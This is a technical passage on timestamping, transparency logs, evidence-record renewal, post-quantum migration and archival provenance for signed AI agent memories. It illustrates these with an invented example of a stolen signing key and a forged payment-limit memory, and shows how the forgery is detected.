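The proof sets a minimum age but no maximum. If the company obtained a timestamp for the user's £5,000 limit on 10 January, the limit is at least that old. If it waited until September, the timestamp would show only that the limit existed by September, whether the agent wrote it in January or a minute before the timestamp. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, therefore treat a timestamp in general as evidence only that nobody has back-dated a document. A timestamp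 is also no evidence that the document is true. The false bank account, which the agent stored on 12 January, could have a genuine January timestamp.

Proving that a record is no older than a certain date takes different evidence. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains both kinds of proof in terms of cause and effect. A record's owner can show that it existed before a given date by using it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the publication of its hash. To show that it was created no earlier than that date, its author includes something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

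### Asking an authority for a timestamp

The usual protocol for timestamps is RFC 3161, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define an exchange that would work like this for a signed memory:

1. The agent's software hashes the signature on the memory. It sends the hash to a timestamping authority, along with the name of the hash function and a random number.
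2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result with a key it uses only for timestamps.
3. The authority returns the signed result, called a token.
4. The software checks the authority's signature and certificate, and confirms that the token contains the hash and random number it sent.

The random number stops an attacker from passing off an old reply as a new one. A token can also include the accuracy of its timestamp. For example, a time of 12:00:00 with an accuracy of one second means the authority made the token between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01.

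The authority learns little because it receives only the hash. Under the standard, it may check only the hash's length and may not name the requester in the token. A hash of a short text can still reveal the text, because anyone who suspects that a memory reads "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" can hash that sentence and compare the two hashes. Hashing the agent's signature instead avoids this problem, since an outsider can't compute that signature for a guessed text.

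A dishonest authority could lie about the time, as could anyone who stole its key. Neither could forge the agent's signature, so the September thief would need the authority's help as well as the January key. Adams and colleagues warn that if the authority's key is stolen, nobody can trust any token signed with it. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token it issues, which may help to separate genuine tokens from back-dated ones, or that the customer get tokens from two authorities.

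As with an agent's signing key, an authority that retires its key should give a reason when it revokes the certificate. Otherwise, verifiers must reject every token it signed with that key.

Customers have to judge for themselves whether a timestamping authority is trustworthy, because RFC 3161 sets no overall security requirements for running one. It also allows a company to run its own authority, which would not reassure an auditor who suspects the company. *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection* (Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, 2016) proves that a timestamp-based scheme resists forgery, but the proof assumes that authorities sign the correct time.

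### Dating the text or the signature

A verifier also needs to know what the authority timestamped. Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens*, set out a standard way to carry RFC 3161 tokens inside signed records. The records use COSE, a compact format for signed data. This standard, RFC 9921, has two modes:

- *COSE, then timestamp.* The signer signs the record and then gets a token for the signature. The token shows that the signature existed by that time.
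- *Timestamp, then COSE.* The signer gets a token for the text and then signs the text and token together. The token shows that the text existed by that time, and that the signature came later.

A verifier who confuses the date a text existed with the date it was signed could accept a forgery. Suppose an attacker in January gets a timestamp token for the text "The user has raised the payment limit to £50,000". The timestamping authority sees only a hash, so it has no reason to refuse. In September, the attacker obtains the signing key that was in use in January and signs the text and token together. The token is genuine and dated January, but the signature was made eight months later.

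Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert warn about this attack and tell verifiers to determine the signing time only from tokens that cover the signature. Their introduction is less careful, because it describes a record in the text-first mode as signed "at least at the time specified by the TSA" (the timestamping authority), which a reader could easily take as proof of an early signature.

Using both modes would establish an earliest and a latest time for the signature. Buldas, Laud and colleagues describe a similar method in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*. The signer timestamps a random number, puts that timestamp in the document, signs the document, and then timestamps the signature. The signing must have happened between the two timestamps, so if they are five seconds apart, a verifier knows the signing time to within five seconds. The text itself could be much older, because someone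 can sign a text long after it was written.

This would be useful if a rule required a recent confirmation of a supplier's account. A token for the signature alone would not stop someone from presenting an old signed confirmation as new, since they could get the token today.

### Linking each timestamp to earlier ones

Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to stop a timestamping service from lying even if it wanted to. Their solution makes each timestamp depend on the ones before it. In simplified form:

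link(n) = H(hash(n), time(n), link(n−1))

Suppose the service issued 1,000 timestamps in January, and in September the thief bribes it to insert the forged memory after number 400. The insertion changes link 401 and every later link, so they no longer match the timestamps other customers hold. The service also can't prepare a timestamp for a future date, because it would need the requests that will arrive just before that date.

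The service could still cheat in one way, by building an entire fake chain long enough that anyone checking it would give up. Publishing a link value in a newspaper prevents this, because a fake chain would have to produce the value already in print. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which includes 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

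Following a long chain link by link is slow, so Bayer and colleagues proposed combining the hashes from each period in a tree and publishing only the root. They pointed out that a root printed in a newspaper also ends up on library microfilm in many places, which makes it very hard to alter.

A timestamping service can still falsify a document's date between publications. Maniatis and colleagues describe services that group requests into rounds of about a second but publish a value only about once a week. Such a service could shift a document's date by a few days, but not from September to January. Verifiers also need an authentic copy of the published value, which may be hard to find decades later.

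Links prove the order of timestamps, but the stated times could still be wrong. Buldas and colleagues suggest that customers who distrust the service's clock submit their own random numbers for timestamping at times they have noted, then check where a disputed timestamp falls among the resulting timestamps. A service accused of back-dating can defend itself by presenting every timestamp from the disputed round and showing that together they give the published value.

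Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash selects several users at random, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A forger would have to keep rewording the document until its hash selected only accomplices. If a tenth of users are dishonest, this takes about 10¹⁰ attempts with 10 signers, which a computer can manage, and about 10²⁰ with 20. The scheme works only if the selected users are available when the request arrives.

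### Transparency logs

A transparency log is an append-only list whose operator can't remove or alter an entry without risking discovery. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes such logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents with PunkGo, a program that logs an agent's actions on the user's own computer.

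These logs use a Merkle tree and offer two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, using the short list of hashes described earlier. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with the whole of an older version, unchanged. Suppose an auditor has kept the root of a log with four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies h5678, the combined hash of the four new entries, and the auditor checks that:

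new root = H(old root, h5678)

If the operator had changed or dropped any of the first four entries, the old root would no longer lead to the new one.

Consistency proofs don't help a reader who has no earlier root. In September, a dishonest company could rebuild its log with the £50,000 memory among the January entries and give that version to a newly installed payment gate, while still showing the auditor the original log. Each version is internally consistent, so neither the gate nor the auditor would detect the problem unless they compared roots.

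Outside witnesses make this kind of split much harder. Under the *tlog witness* specification, the log's operator sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the last version it saw, then returns a dated signature. Under *tlog cosignature*, the specification for these signatures, readers check that enough witnesses have signed before they trust an inclusion proof.

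Suppose there are five witnesses and each reader requires signatures from three. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would not do. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses. This protection works only if the gate and the auditor rely on the same five witnesses. If they relied on separate groups, the operator could show each group a different log. A new witness has no earlier version to compare against, so its first signature is weak evidence.

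PunkGo doesn't yet have this protection. Zhang notes that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree, and that preventing this would require trusted hardware and a record of the roots kept elsewhere. Log software now makes witnesses easier to use. *Tessera v1.0 is here*, from transparency.dev, describes built-in support for witnesses, a growing public witness network, and speeds above 10,000 entries per second.

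A log protects an entry's position better than its date. In the first version of Rekor, the log that Sigstore runs, the time came from Rekor's own clock and was not part of the data in the log's tree. Sigstore acknowledges that someone could have changed the time without being detected. With Rekor v2, signers get timestamps from a separate authority, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2* describes support for witnesses.

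### SCITT and its current status

The IETF has a general design for such logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design and focuses on software suppliers, but the logs can hold other signed statements. To register a memory, the company would send the signed memory, or a signed statement of its hash, to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the entry to its log, and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

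The service must also use the same log to register its policies and the root keys it trusts. This would help an auditor in September find out which checks the service applied in January. Registration proves only that the issuer made the statement, not that the statement is true. An issuer can also choose not to register a statement, so Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues advise readers to reject statements that have no receipt from a service they trust.

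Before adding a record to its log, a SCITT service must remove any data that the signature doesn't cover. This includes a token for the signature, because the signer can get one only after signing. The text-first mode exists partly to keep a token inside the signed data, so that it survives registration. A company that wants independent evidence of the signing time should therefore keep the token for the signature with the memory, outside the log.

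Keeping that token would also help if somebody stole the service's receipt key. The service could then roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. A memory registered after that point would have to be registered again with a later time, but its separate token would still show the original date.

Both designs are now Proposed Standards, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. The token format came out in February 2026 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9921 on CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter*, 2026), and the SCITT architecture followed in June as RFC 9943. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page shows that some supporting documents are unfinished. The document on how programs communicate with a SCITT service is in final editing. One receipt format goes before the IETF's steering group on 17 December 2026, and another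 became a working-group draft in November. The page also lists 39 related proposals, many about AI agents, that the working group has not adopted.

### The cost of timestamping in batches

A company can cover many signed memories with one token by putting their hashes in a Merkle tree and getting a token for the root. Each memory then needs its own inclusion proof, which grows by one hash whenever the batch doubles. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so each proof for a batch of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) memories takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

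| Memories in the batch | Hashes per proof | Bytes per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 160 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 |

Zhang measured 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries, matching the calculated size. At 20 memories a day, one agent would take over 140 years to fill the largest batch in the table, so that size would suit a company with tens of thousands of agents.

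Storing all 1,048,576 proofs separately would take about 671 megabytes. The company could instead store the tree once, in about 67 megabytes, and compute each proof when needed. The sample token in RFC 9921 is about 5.5 kilobytes, mostly certificates, so a million separate tokens of that size would take about 5.5 gigabytes.

The timestamp token covers only the root of the hash tree, so the company must keep either the tree or the proof for each record. Rebuilding a lost tree requires every hash in the batch, including the hashes of memories the agent has since deleted.

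### How often to close a batch

Until a batch closes, there is no outside evidence of what the company's memories contain. Suppose the company closes a batch every midnight. At 3 pm on 10 January, an intruder who can edit the database and use the signing key changes that morning's limit from £5,000 to £50,000 and signs it again. The midnight tree covers the altered version, and the token for the tree is genuine. If the intruder made the same change a day later, the altered memory would not match the midnight tree. Closing a batch every hour would reduce the window for such a change from 24 hours to one.

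The interval also matters when the company changes keys. If the agent signs a memory on the afternoon of 31 March and the batch closes the next morning, the token will be dated after the certificate expired, and a strict verifier would reject a genuine memory. The company should close a batch just before each rotation. If certificates last only minutes, it would have to get the token almost immediately.

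Long intervals also increase the damage from a stolen key. In the earlier example, a thief copied the key on 10 February, which cast doubt on about 1,000 genuine memories with later timestamps. If the company closed its batches weekly, up to 140 more could be in doubt because the agent stored them before the theft but the company timestamped them afterwards.

Tokens take up too little storage to justify waiting. At 5.5 kilobytes each, hourly tokens would total about 48 megabytes a year, and tokens every minute about 2.9 gigabytes. The authority's fees may matter more.

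### Exposing the forged January memory

Suppose the thief signs the £50,000 memory, dates it 15 January and gets a genuine token for the signature on 18 September. A verifier who follows the procedure from Adams and colleagues would proceed as follows:

1. Check the signature with the January public key. It passes.
2. Check that the token is genuine and covers this signature. It passes.
3. Check that the token's date falls within the certificate's period, 1 January to 31 March. It fails, because the date is 18 September.

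The third check exposes the forgery. If the certificate had not expired by September but the company had revoked it in April, the verifier would reject the memory because the token is dated after the revocation.

The thief could try to avoid the September date in other ways.

| What the thief tries | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the token | The gate requires a token for every memory |
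| Attaches a January token from another memory | The hash in the token doesn't match the forged signature |
| Attaches a January token for the same text | The token covers the text and not the signature |
| Claims that the memory was in a January batch | No list of hashes leads from the forged memory to the January root |
| Gets a back-dated token from a dishonest authority | The thief has no matching token from a second authority, or the published chain has no such entry |

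Each check in the right-hand column works only if the company set it up beforehand. For example, a gate that checks only one authority's token would accept the back-dated one. A company that starts timestamping late can't easily require a token for every memory. If it began in March, its January memories would have no tokens, and the thief could exploit an exception for older memories. The company could instead check all its existing memories in March and timestamp them in a single batch. The tokens would show that each memory existed before the thief found the key, though not that any of them dates from January.

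## Renewing timestamps before they stop being reliable

The January token that exposes the September forgery is a signed message, so it can become unreliable too. The timestamping authority's certificate will expire. Before then, somebody may steal the authority's key, or researchers may break its signature algorithm. If the hash function is broken, an attacker may be able to find a different text that matches the genuine token. A published chain of hashes like Surety's has no key to steal, but it still depends on its hash function.

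The remedy is to renew the timestamp by placing a new one over the old data and the old evidence while that evidence is still reliable. Suppose a company renews a January token two years later, and the old signature algorithm fails the year after. Anybody can then forge a token dated January. But the new timestamp shows that the original token existed before the failure, when only the authority could have made it, so a verifier can still trust its date.

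### What the new timestamp has to cover

An owner can easily renew the wrong thing. *Long-lived digital integrity using short-lived hash functions* (Haber, 2006) explains this with a document x and its old timestamp certificate c1. Here, x could be the memory of the user's £5,000 limit and c1 its January token. The owner could send any of three things to a newer timestamping system.

- *x alone.* The new certificate shows that the memory exists now. It is no evidence about January, so the original date is lost.
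- *c1 alone.* The new certificate shows that the January token is old. But the token contains only a hash of the memory. If somebody later finds another text x′ with the same old hash, the token and its renewal fit x′ just as well, and a £50,000 limit could acquire a January date.
- *The pair (x, c1).* The new system hashes the memory itself with a new hash function, so x′ no longer fits. The new certificate also covers the January token, which keeps its date.

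Haber and Stornetta suggested sending c1 alone in their 1991 paper, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected soon afterwards. Haber returned to the subject in 2006 because of new attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used hash functions. Surety, which had been running both side by side, switched to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 in 2005 and offered to renew its customers' older certificates.

An attack on a hash function doesn't immediately make every old timestamp worthless. Attackers usually first learn to create two texts together that share a hash. To replace the user's limit, a forger would have to match a text that somebody else has already fixed, which is much harder. With only the easier attack, though, a fraudster could write a harmless notice and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one timestamped, and swap them later. Buldas and Laur (2006) showed that secure timestamping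 doesn't strictly require a hash function to resist either attack, but a published attack of either kind is still a good reason to renew promptly.

For signed documents, somebody also has to keep the data that a verifier needs to check the signer's key, such as certificates and revocation lists. In one arrangement Haber describes, the recipient collects this data and timestamps it together with the document and signature. In the other, the signer timestamps only the document and signature and relies on a trustworthy archive to keep the rest. The first seems safer for agent memory, because the only copies of an agent's certificate may be inside the company that runs it.

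The customer also has to take part in some renewals. A timestamp can involve a client-side hash, which the customer computes from the text, and server-side hashes, which the service uses to link timestamps together. The service never receives the text, so it can't replace the client-side hash by itself. A customer who leaves renewal entirely to the service may end up with only c1 renewed.

The international standard for timestamping services, ISO/IEC 18014, is ambiguous about how to renew client-side hashes. Meng and Chen (2021), in *Reviewing ISO/IEC Standard for Time-stamping Services*, found that inconsistent or missing instructions could leave a service that follows the standard unable to renew tokens as intended, and they propose a fix for each problem. Until a provider has adopted such fixes, a company should ask the provider exactly what its renewals cover.

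### Evidence records

An evidence record is the chain of timestamps and supporting data that shows an archived object has existed unchanged since a given date. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), published as RFC 4998, defines a standard format for these records. The format is intended for signed data that an archive must keep for 30 years or more. RFC 6283 (Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011) defines an XML version.

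A record begins with a timestamp token for the root of a Merkle tree, which can group a memory with its signature. There are then two ways to renew the record.

| | Timestamp renewal | Hash-tree renewal |
|---|---|---|
| When the archive needs it | The authority's certificate is about to expire, or the algorithms behind its signature are weakening | The hash function used to build the tree is weakening |
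| What the archive must read | The old tokens | Every memory it still holds, and all the earlier timestamps |
| What the new token covers | The old tokens | The memories and their earlier timestamps, hashed with a new function |

In timestamp renewal, the archive hashes the old token and gets a new token for that hash. It can also put many old tokens in one tree and renew them all at once. Hash-tree renewal takes more steps:

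1. Choose a new hash function H that is still secure.
2. Hash each memory d with H.
3. Hash all the earlier timestamps for that memory with H.
4. Combine the two results and hash them again, which gives h′ = H(H(d), H(earlier timestamps)).
5. Build a new tree from these values and get a token for its root.

The value h′ is another form of Haber's pair (x, c1). Timestamp renewal, by contrast, resembles sending c1 alone, and it is safe only while the hash function that ties each memory to the tree remains secure. An archive that kept relying on timestamp renewal after that function failed would repeat the mistake from 1991.

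The difference in work between the two kinds of renewal matters less for agent memories than for scanned documents or films. A company that gets a token every hour has 26,280 of them after three years, or about 145 megabytes at 5.5 kilobytes each. Timestamp renewal could cover them all with one new token and add 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, to each proof. An agent that stores 20 memories a day would accumulate 21,900 over the same three years. If they average one kilobyte, they take up about 22 megabytes, less than the tokens. The company could therefore reread everything at each renewal and never have to work out which kind it needs. Haber's own archive design, the Content Integrity Service, always renews the data and the evidence together, according to *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems* by Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann. Renewing the data requires the original text, so it won't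 work for a memory that the agent's software has since overwritten.

### Checking a renewed record

A verifier works through the record from the beginning. It checks that:

- the first token covers the memory;
- each token was still valid when the archive got the next one;
- each hash function was still secure when the archive replaced it;
- the last token is valid today.

After each renewal, the archive has to monitor only the newest token and the algorithms behind it. However, missing even one renewal deadline breaks the chain of timestamps. If a company renews a month after the authority's certificate expired, the new token still proves that the memory existed by the renewal date, but a strict verifier will no longer accept the January date.

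A stolen authority key is harder to deal with than an expired certificate. Gondrom and colleagues list such a theft as a reason to renew timestamps, but a renewal after the theft shows only that the old token existed by the time of renewal. The thief could have made it between the theft and the renewal. Their advice on redundancy is more helpful: keep at least two evidence records with different hash functions, from authorities that use different signature algorithms. If one authority's key or algorithm turns out to have failed earlier than anyone knew, the other record remains valid.

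One optional field in the format can hold certificates, revocation data and notes on how long each algorithm counted as secure. No timestamp covers that field, so someone who can edit the record could change it. Gondrom and colleagues recommend storing the data needed to check a token inside the token where possible. The next renewal then protects that data. The instructions for hash-tree renewal are also inconsistent. The numbered steps join the two hashes in step 4 above without sorting them, while the worked example sorts them first. If the archive's software follows one and the verifier's follows the other, genuine evidence will fail the check.

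Encryption causes a further problem, because an evidence record protects an exact sequence of bits. If the company timestamps encrypted memories and later re-encrypts them with a new key, the new files won't match the old hashes. The company can avoid this by timestamping the signed text before encrypting it. Renewal also can't restore secrecy. *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) points out that nobody can make an attacker forget leaked information. Somebody who copies encrypted memories today can read them as soon as the encryption fails, whatever the owner has done since.

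### Signature levels for JSON records

Evidence records can be separate from the data they protect. Another approach adds the evidence to the signed record itself, in stages. *Long-Term Validation for JSON Web Signature (LTV-JWS)* (Miyachi, 2026) proposes this for JSON, a text format that many programs use for structured data and that would suit agent memories. The proposal has four levels.

| Level | What it adds | What the new timestamp covers |
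|---|---|---|
| SIG-B | A signature, with a hash of the signer's certificate in the signed data | No timestamp yet |
| SIG-T | A timestamp | The signed header, the text and the signature |
| SIG-LTV | The certificates and revocation data needed to check the signature and the timestamp | No new timestamp |
| SIG-LTA | An archive timestamp | Everything added so far |

To renew, the owner adds the data needed to check the latest archive timestamp, then gets another archive timestamp over the whole record. None of this changes the original signature.

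In the invented example, the company could bring the record of the £5,000 limit to SIG-T on 10 January. An auditor in September would then know when the signature existed, but would still need evidence that the agent's certificate was valid at the time. By September, the issuer may have stopped publishing information about the certificate, which expired in March. A record at SIG-LTV already contains the evidence. Because the company added this evidence after signing, the January signature doesn't cover it, and it needs the protection of the archive timestamp at SIG-LTA.

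Each archive timestamp hashes the text again along with all the earlier evidence, so if the company uses a new hash function for the latest one, it automatically gets Haber's pair. The exception is when the signed record only lists outside files, such as the supplier's email, and their hashes. The archive timestamp then covers the email's listed hash but not the email itself. For this case, Miyachi provides an optional list of "rehashes", in which the owner records a new hash for each file before getting the next archive timestamp. An owner who skips this step could end up with a well-protected signature over a file that somebody can replace.

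A check can return valid, invalid or indeterminate. An indeterminate result usually means that a certificate or some revocation data is missing. Miyachi warns that the result also depends on the verifier's policy, so a valid signature can later become indeterminate or invalid if the verifier stops trusting an issuer. A payment gate needs a rule for indeterminate results, and refusing the payment or asking the user seems sensible.

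LTV-JWS is far from a standard. Miyachi submitted it as an individual proposal, and it reached the agenda of the IETF's working group on JSON signatures. The June 2026 version expires on 27 December 2026. The approach is better established, since it follows XAdES, an existing long-term format for XML signatures.

Some engineers consider such formats too cumbersome. Those proposing an alternative describe earlier attempts as "very complex" in a message to an IETF mailing list, *Signature Validation Token (SVT)*. Their design, set out in the IETF's *Signature Validation Token* (2022), has a trusted authority check a signature once and sign a statement that it was valid at that time. Later verifiers check only the statement, which is much simpler, but they have to trust that the authority checked the signature properly. Geihs makes the same point about notary schemes that delete the old evidence,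 so that nobody can repeat the notary's checks. A company that used such tokens for speed would do well to keep the original signatures and certificates too. The token is itself a signed message, so it will also need replacing eventually.

### What the security proofs assume

Archives adopted renewal long before anyone had proved it secure. Geihs gives a proof for timestamps that rely on signatures. To forge a long-term record, an attacker has to forge a token from at least one timestamping service while that service is still in use. This gives a simple bound:

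P(forged record) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here pᵢ is the attacker's chance of forging a token from service i during its period of use. With 65,536 services and a chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ for each, the total is at most 2⁻¹¹². The proof allows for an attacker who gains computing power over the years, or even switches to a quantum computer. The attacker may also obtain each service's key after its period of use, which does no harm if the owner renewed in time. The proof assumes that the services' clocks can be trusted and that nobody steals a key while it is in use.

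An earlier proof by Geihs and colleagues deals specifically with evidence records, including both kinds of renewal, but is weaker in two respects. It assumes that the attacker's computing speed never changes and that the archive is a trusted notary that checks old timestamps and vouches for them. In the actual standard, the final verifier checks them all, so the result applies to a modified version of the scheme, as Geihs and colleagues acknowledge.

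*Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) found that the security of timestamps that rely on published hashes declines with the cube of time. The proof needs a stronger assumption about hash functions than usual, roughly that anyone who publishes a hash already knows a text that produces it. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a number today and, decades later, look for a text that hashes to it.

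In his dissertation, Geihs works out the bound for a practical case:

attacker's chance ≤ 12 × t³ × (N × R)² × L × δ

- t is the number of years.
- N is the number of documents under each published root.
- R is the number of roots published each year.
- L is the number of new timestamping services each year.
- δ is a base figure for how likely an attacker is to defeat the hash function.

The cube arises because the number of services grows with t and the square of the number of published roots grows with t². The table uses Geihs's figures of about 4.3 billion documents per root (2³²), 365 roots a year and ten new services a year. The results for δ = 2⁻¹⁹² come from the dissertation, and the last column applies the same formula to a weaker hash function.

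| Years | Bound with δ = 2⁻¹⁹² | Bound with δ = 2⁻¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁴ | 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| 10 | 2⁻⁹⁴ | 2⁻³⁰ |
| 100 | 2⁻⁸⁴ | 2⁻²⁰ |

A bound of 2⁻²⁰ is about one in a million, which is uncomfortably high for evidence in a serious dispute. But it is only an upper limit, and known attacks do not necessarily reach it. Time also affects the bound less than the cube suggests. Extending the period from one year to a hundred raises the bound by a factor of about a million (2²⁰), while cutting each root from 2³² documents to 2²⁰ lowers it by a factor of about 17 million (2²⁴). For a memory that an agent keeps for nine months, the cubic loss makes no practical difference.

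All of these results depend on renewing before the old method fails. Haber concedes that this assumption is "arguably questionable" but considers it reasonable in practice, because attacks on hash functions tend to improve gradually, which gives archives time to switch. No proof can guarantee that they will have that time. An attacker who finds a sudden break and keeps it secret could forge old evidence and have it renewed along with everything else. This risk is another reason to keep a second record under different algorithms.

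### Moving old evidence to post-quantum signatures

Quantum computers are the clearest example of a threat that comes with advance warning. A sufficiently powerful one could derive a private key from its public key in RSA and in elliptic-curve schemes such as Ed25519. An attacker could then sign a memory with the agent's January key years after the company had destroyed that key. Kao (2025), in *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems*, calls this "harvest-now, forge-later" because the attacker only has to copy the records today and wait.

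In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. After 2030, it would deprecate the weakest versions it still permits. These dates apply to US federal systems, but companies often follow NIST's guidance. A quantum computer able to break these signatures could arrive before 2035, so that year isn't a safe deadline for renewing an archive's evidence.

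Kao, who works for a company that builds audit logs for AI systems in medicine and finance, compares three ways to move such logs to post-quantum signatures. New records can carry both a conventional and a post-quantum signature. For old records, the operator can re-sign each one, or put them in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than conventional ones, as these approximate figures for a single processor core show.

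| Scheme | Signature size | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 35,000 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 5,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 5 |

At these speeds, re-signing a million memories with ML-DSA-65 would take a little over three minutes and produce 3.3 gigabytes of signatures. With SLH-DSA-128s, it would take more than two days and produce 7.9 gigabytes. Signing only a root avoids nearly all of this time and storage.

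Kao assumes that the operator handles old records honestly, whichever method it uses, and that nobody has altered the log beforehand. These methods therefore give little assurance to an auditor who doubts the operator, and the same is true when the company in the example re-signs its memories in April. A timestamp token for the same root from an outside authority with a post-quantum key would be better evidence.

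This migration can take little work, because known quantum attacks threaten these signatures much more than they threaten hash functions. As long as SHA-256 remains sound, timestamp renewal is enough. The archive puts its old tokens in a tree and gets one post-quantum token for the root, without rereading any memories. The agent's old Ed25519 signatures can stay as they are, because a later forgery won't be in any January tree.

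### Is renewal worthwhile for memories a few months old?

Most of the literature on renewal is about records that must be kept for decades, but many agent memories are obsolete within a year. On 20 September, the company's evidence for its January memories is about eight months old. If the timestamping authority follows the key lifetimes that Barker and Barker suggest, its January token is still reliable in September. A key history, one timestamp and saved copies of the certificates are therefore enough to check a January memory without renewal.

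The key rotation on 1 April doesn't change this. It retires the agent's key, not the authority's, and the January token already shows that the agent's signature is older than the rotation. Renewing all timestamps whenever an agent gets a new key would therefore be unnecessary.

Renewal matters for records that the company keeps for years. Kao notes that hospitals, banks and drug companies routinely retain audit logs for ten years or longer. The company might keep a memory that long if it once justified a large payment, even if the agent stopped using it long ago. Over ten years, a certificate will almost certainly expire, and the company may also have to replace an algorithm.

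Evidence can also fail early. The authority's certificate might have been close to expiry when the company got its January token, so the company should check how long a certificate has left before choosing an authority. If a thief copied the authority's key in May and the authority revoked its certificate, verifiers would have to doubt the dates of both January memories. Renewing in March through a different authority would have prevented that doubt by showing that the January token existed before the theft.

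However, nobody can schedule a renewal just before an unexpected theft. For short-lived memories, it is simpler to get tokens from two unrelated authorities at the start, as Adams and colleagues suggest. Ideally, the two would use different signature algorithms, so that a sudden break in one algorithm couldn't affect both.

Renewal preserves the date of the false bank account as well as the date of the user's limit. This would help an investigation but wouldn't make it safer to pay the account.

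### A renewal timetable for the accounts agent

Suppose the company gets its tokens from two authorities whose certificates both expire at the end of the third year, and must keep payment-related memories for seven years. These periods are invented, like the rest of the example.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 10 and 12 January, year 1 | Closes the batch that contains each memory within the hour and gets a token from each authority |
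| By 31 March, year 1 | Saves the agent's certificate, evidence that nobody had revoked it, and the authorities' certificates, then gets an archive timestamp over all of these and the tokens |
| 1 April, year 1 | Adds the old public key to the key history; no renewal |
| 15 June and 1 August, year 1 | No renewal, because a new model or policy doesn't weaken a timestamp |
| 20 September, year 1 | Checks the January evidence before the payment; no renewal |
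| Every January | Reviews the authorities' certificates and the current advice on algorithms |
| October, year 3 | Performs a timestamp renewal, with a post-quantum authority if one is available |
| October, year 6 | Performs another timestamp renewal if the newer certificates are about to expire |
| January, year 8 | Stops renewing the evidence for the January memories |

The renewals in October leave almost three months to fix any problem before the certificates expire. From then on, tokens for new memories should come from the newer certificates, because a token made under the old ones in December of the third year would need renewing within weeks.

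The save in March can't record a theft that nobody has reported yet. If the company discovers on 1 April that somebody copied the agent's key on 10 February, it has to add the theft to the key history, and a verifier has to read the updated history together with the March save.

Some events require action before the next date in the table. If one authority reports a stolen key, the company should immediately get a new timestamp over the other authority's tokens and find a replacement for the first authority. If researchers publish a serious attack on SHA-256, the company should perform a hash-tree renewal of every memory it still has to keep, starting with those whose wording an outsider could have influenced. The memory of the false bank account would be among the first, since it came from an email the fraudster wrote.

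## How archives document provenance, and what agent records can take from it

An investigator who examines the false bank account in September can use its January timestamps to show when it existed. They also need to know which email it came from, which program wrote it and whether anyone has changed it since. Archivists have long dealt with these questions for records whose authors are gone, and much of their practice would work for agent memory.

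### How an archive keeps a digital record credible

Before accepting a file, an archive typically hashes it, compares the result with the hash the sender supplied, identifies the file's format and checks any signature. Archivists call the hash comparison a *fixity check*, and the archive repeats it at intervals for as long as it keeps the file. If a check fails, the archive can restore the file from another copy.

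Fixity checks are good at finding disk errors and careless edits. To catch an intruder who can replace both a file and its stored hash, the archive also needs a hash that someone else holds or has timestamped.

Archivists log each action they take on a record, including failed checks. They also document the record's *chain of custody*, the history of who held it and when. If the supplier's email went from the mail server to the agent's document store and then to a backup, the chain would name whoever was responsible for each copy. If the chain has a gap, nobody can vouch for the email during that period, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone altered it.

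*Digital Preservation Metadata and Improvements to PREMIS in Version 3.0* (Dappert, 2015) distinguishes three goals that are easy to confuse. Fixity means that an object is unchanged, integrity means that it is whole and unimpaired, and authenticity means that it is what it purports to be. For example, an email saved without its attached invoice could pass every fixity check and still be incomplete.

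Authenticity is also a matter of degree. The glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, defines it by how far the evidence leads a person or system to accept an object as genuine. The supplier's email is authentic as a message that reached the company on 12 January, but not as a notice from the supplier. A useful record has to make clear which of these two claims it supports.

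### OAIS, PREMIS and PROV

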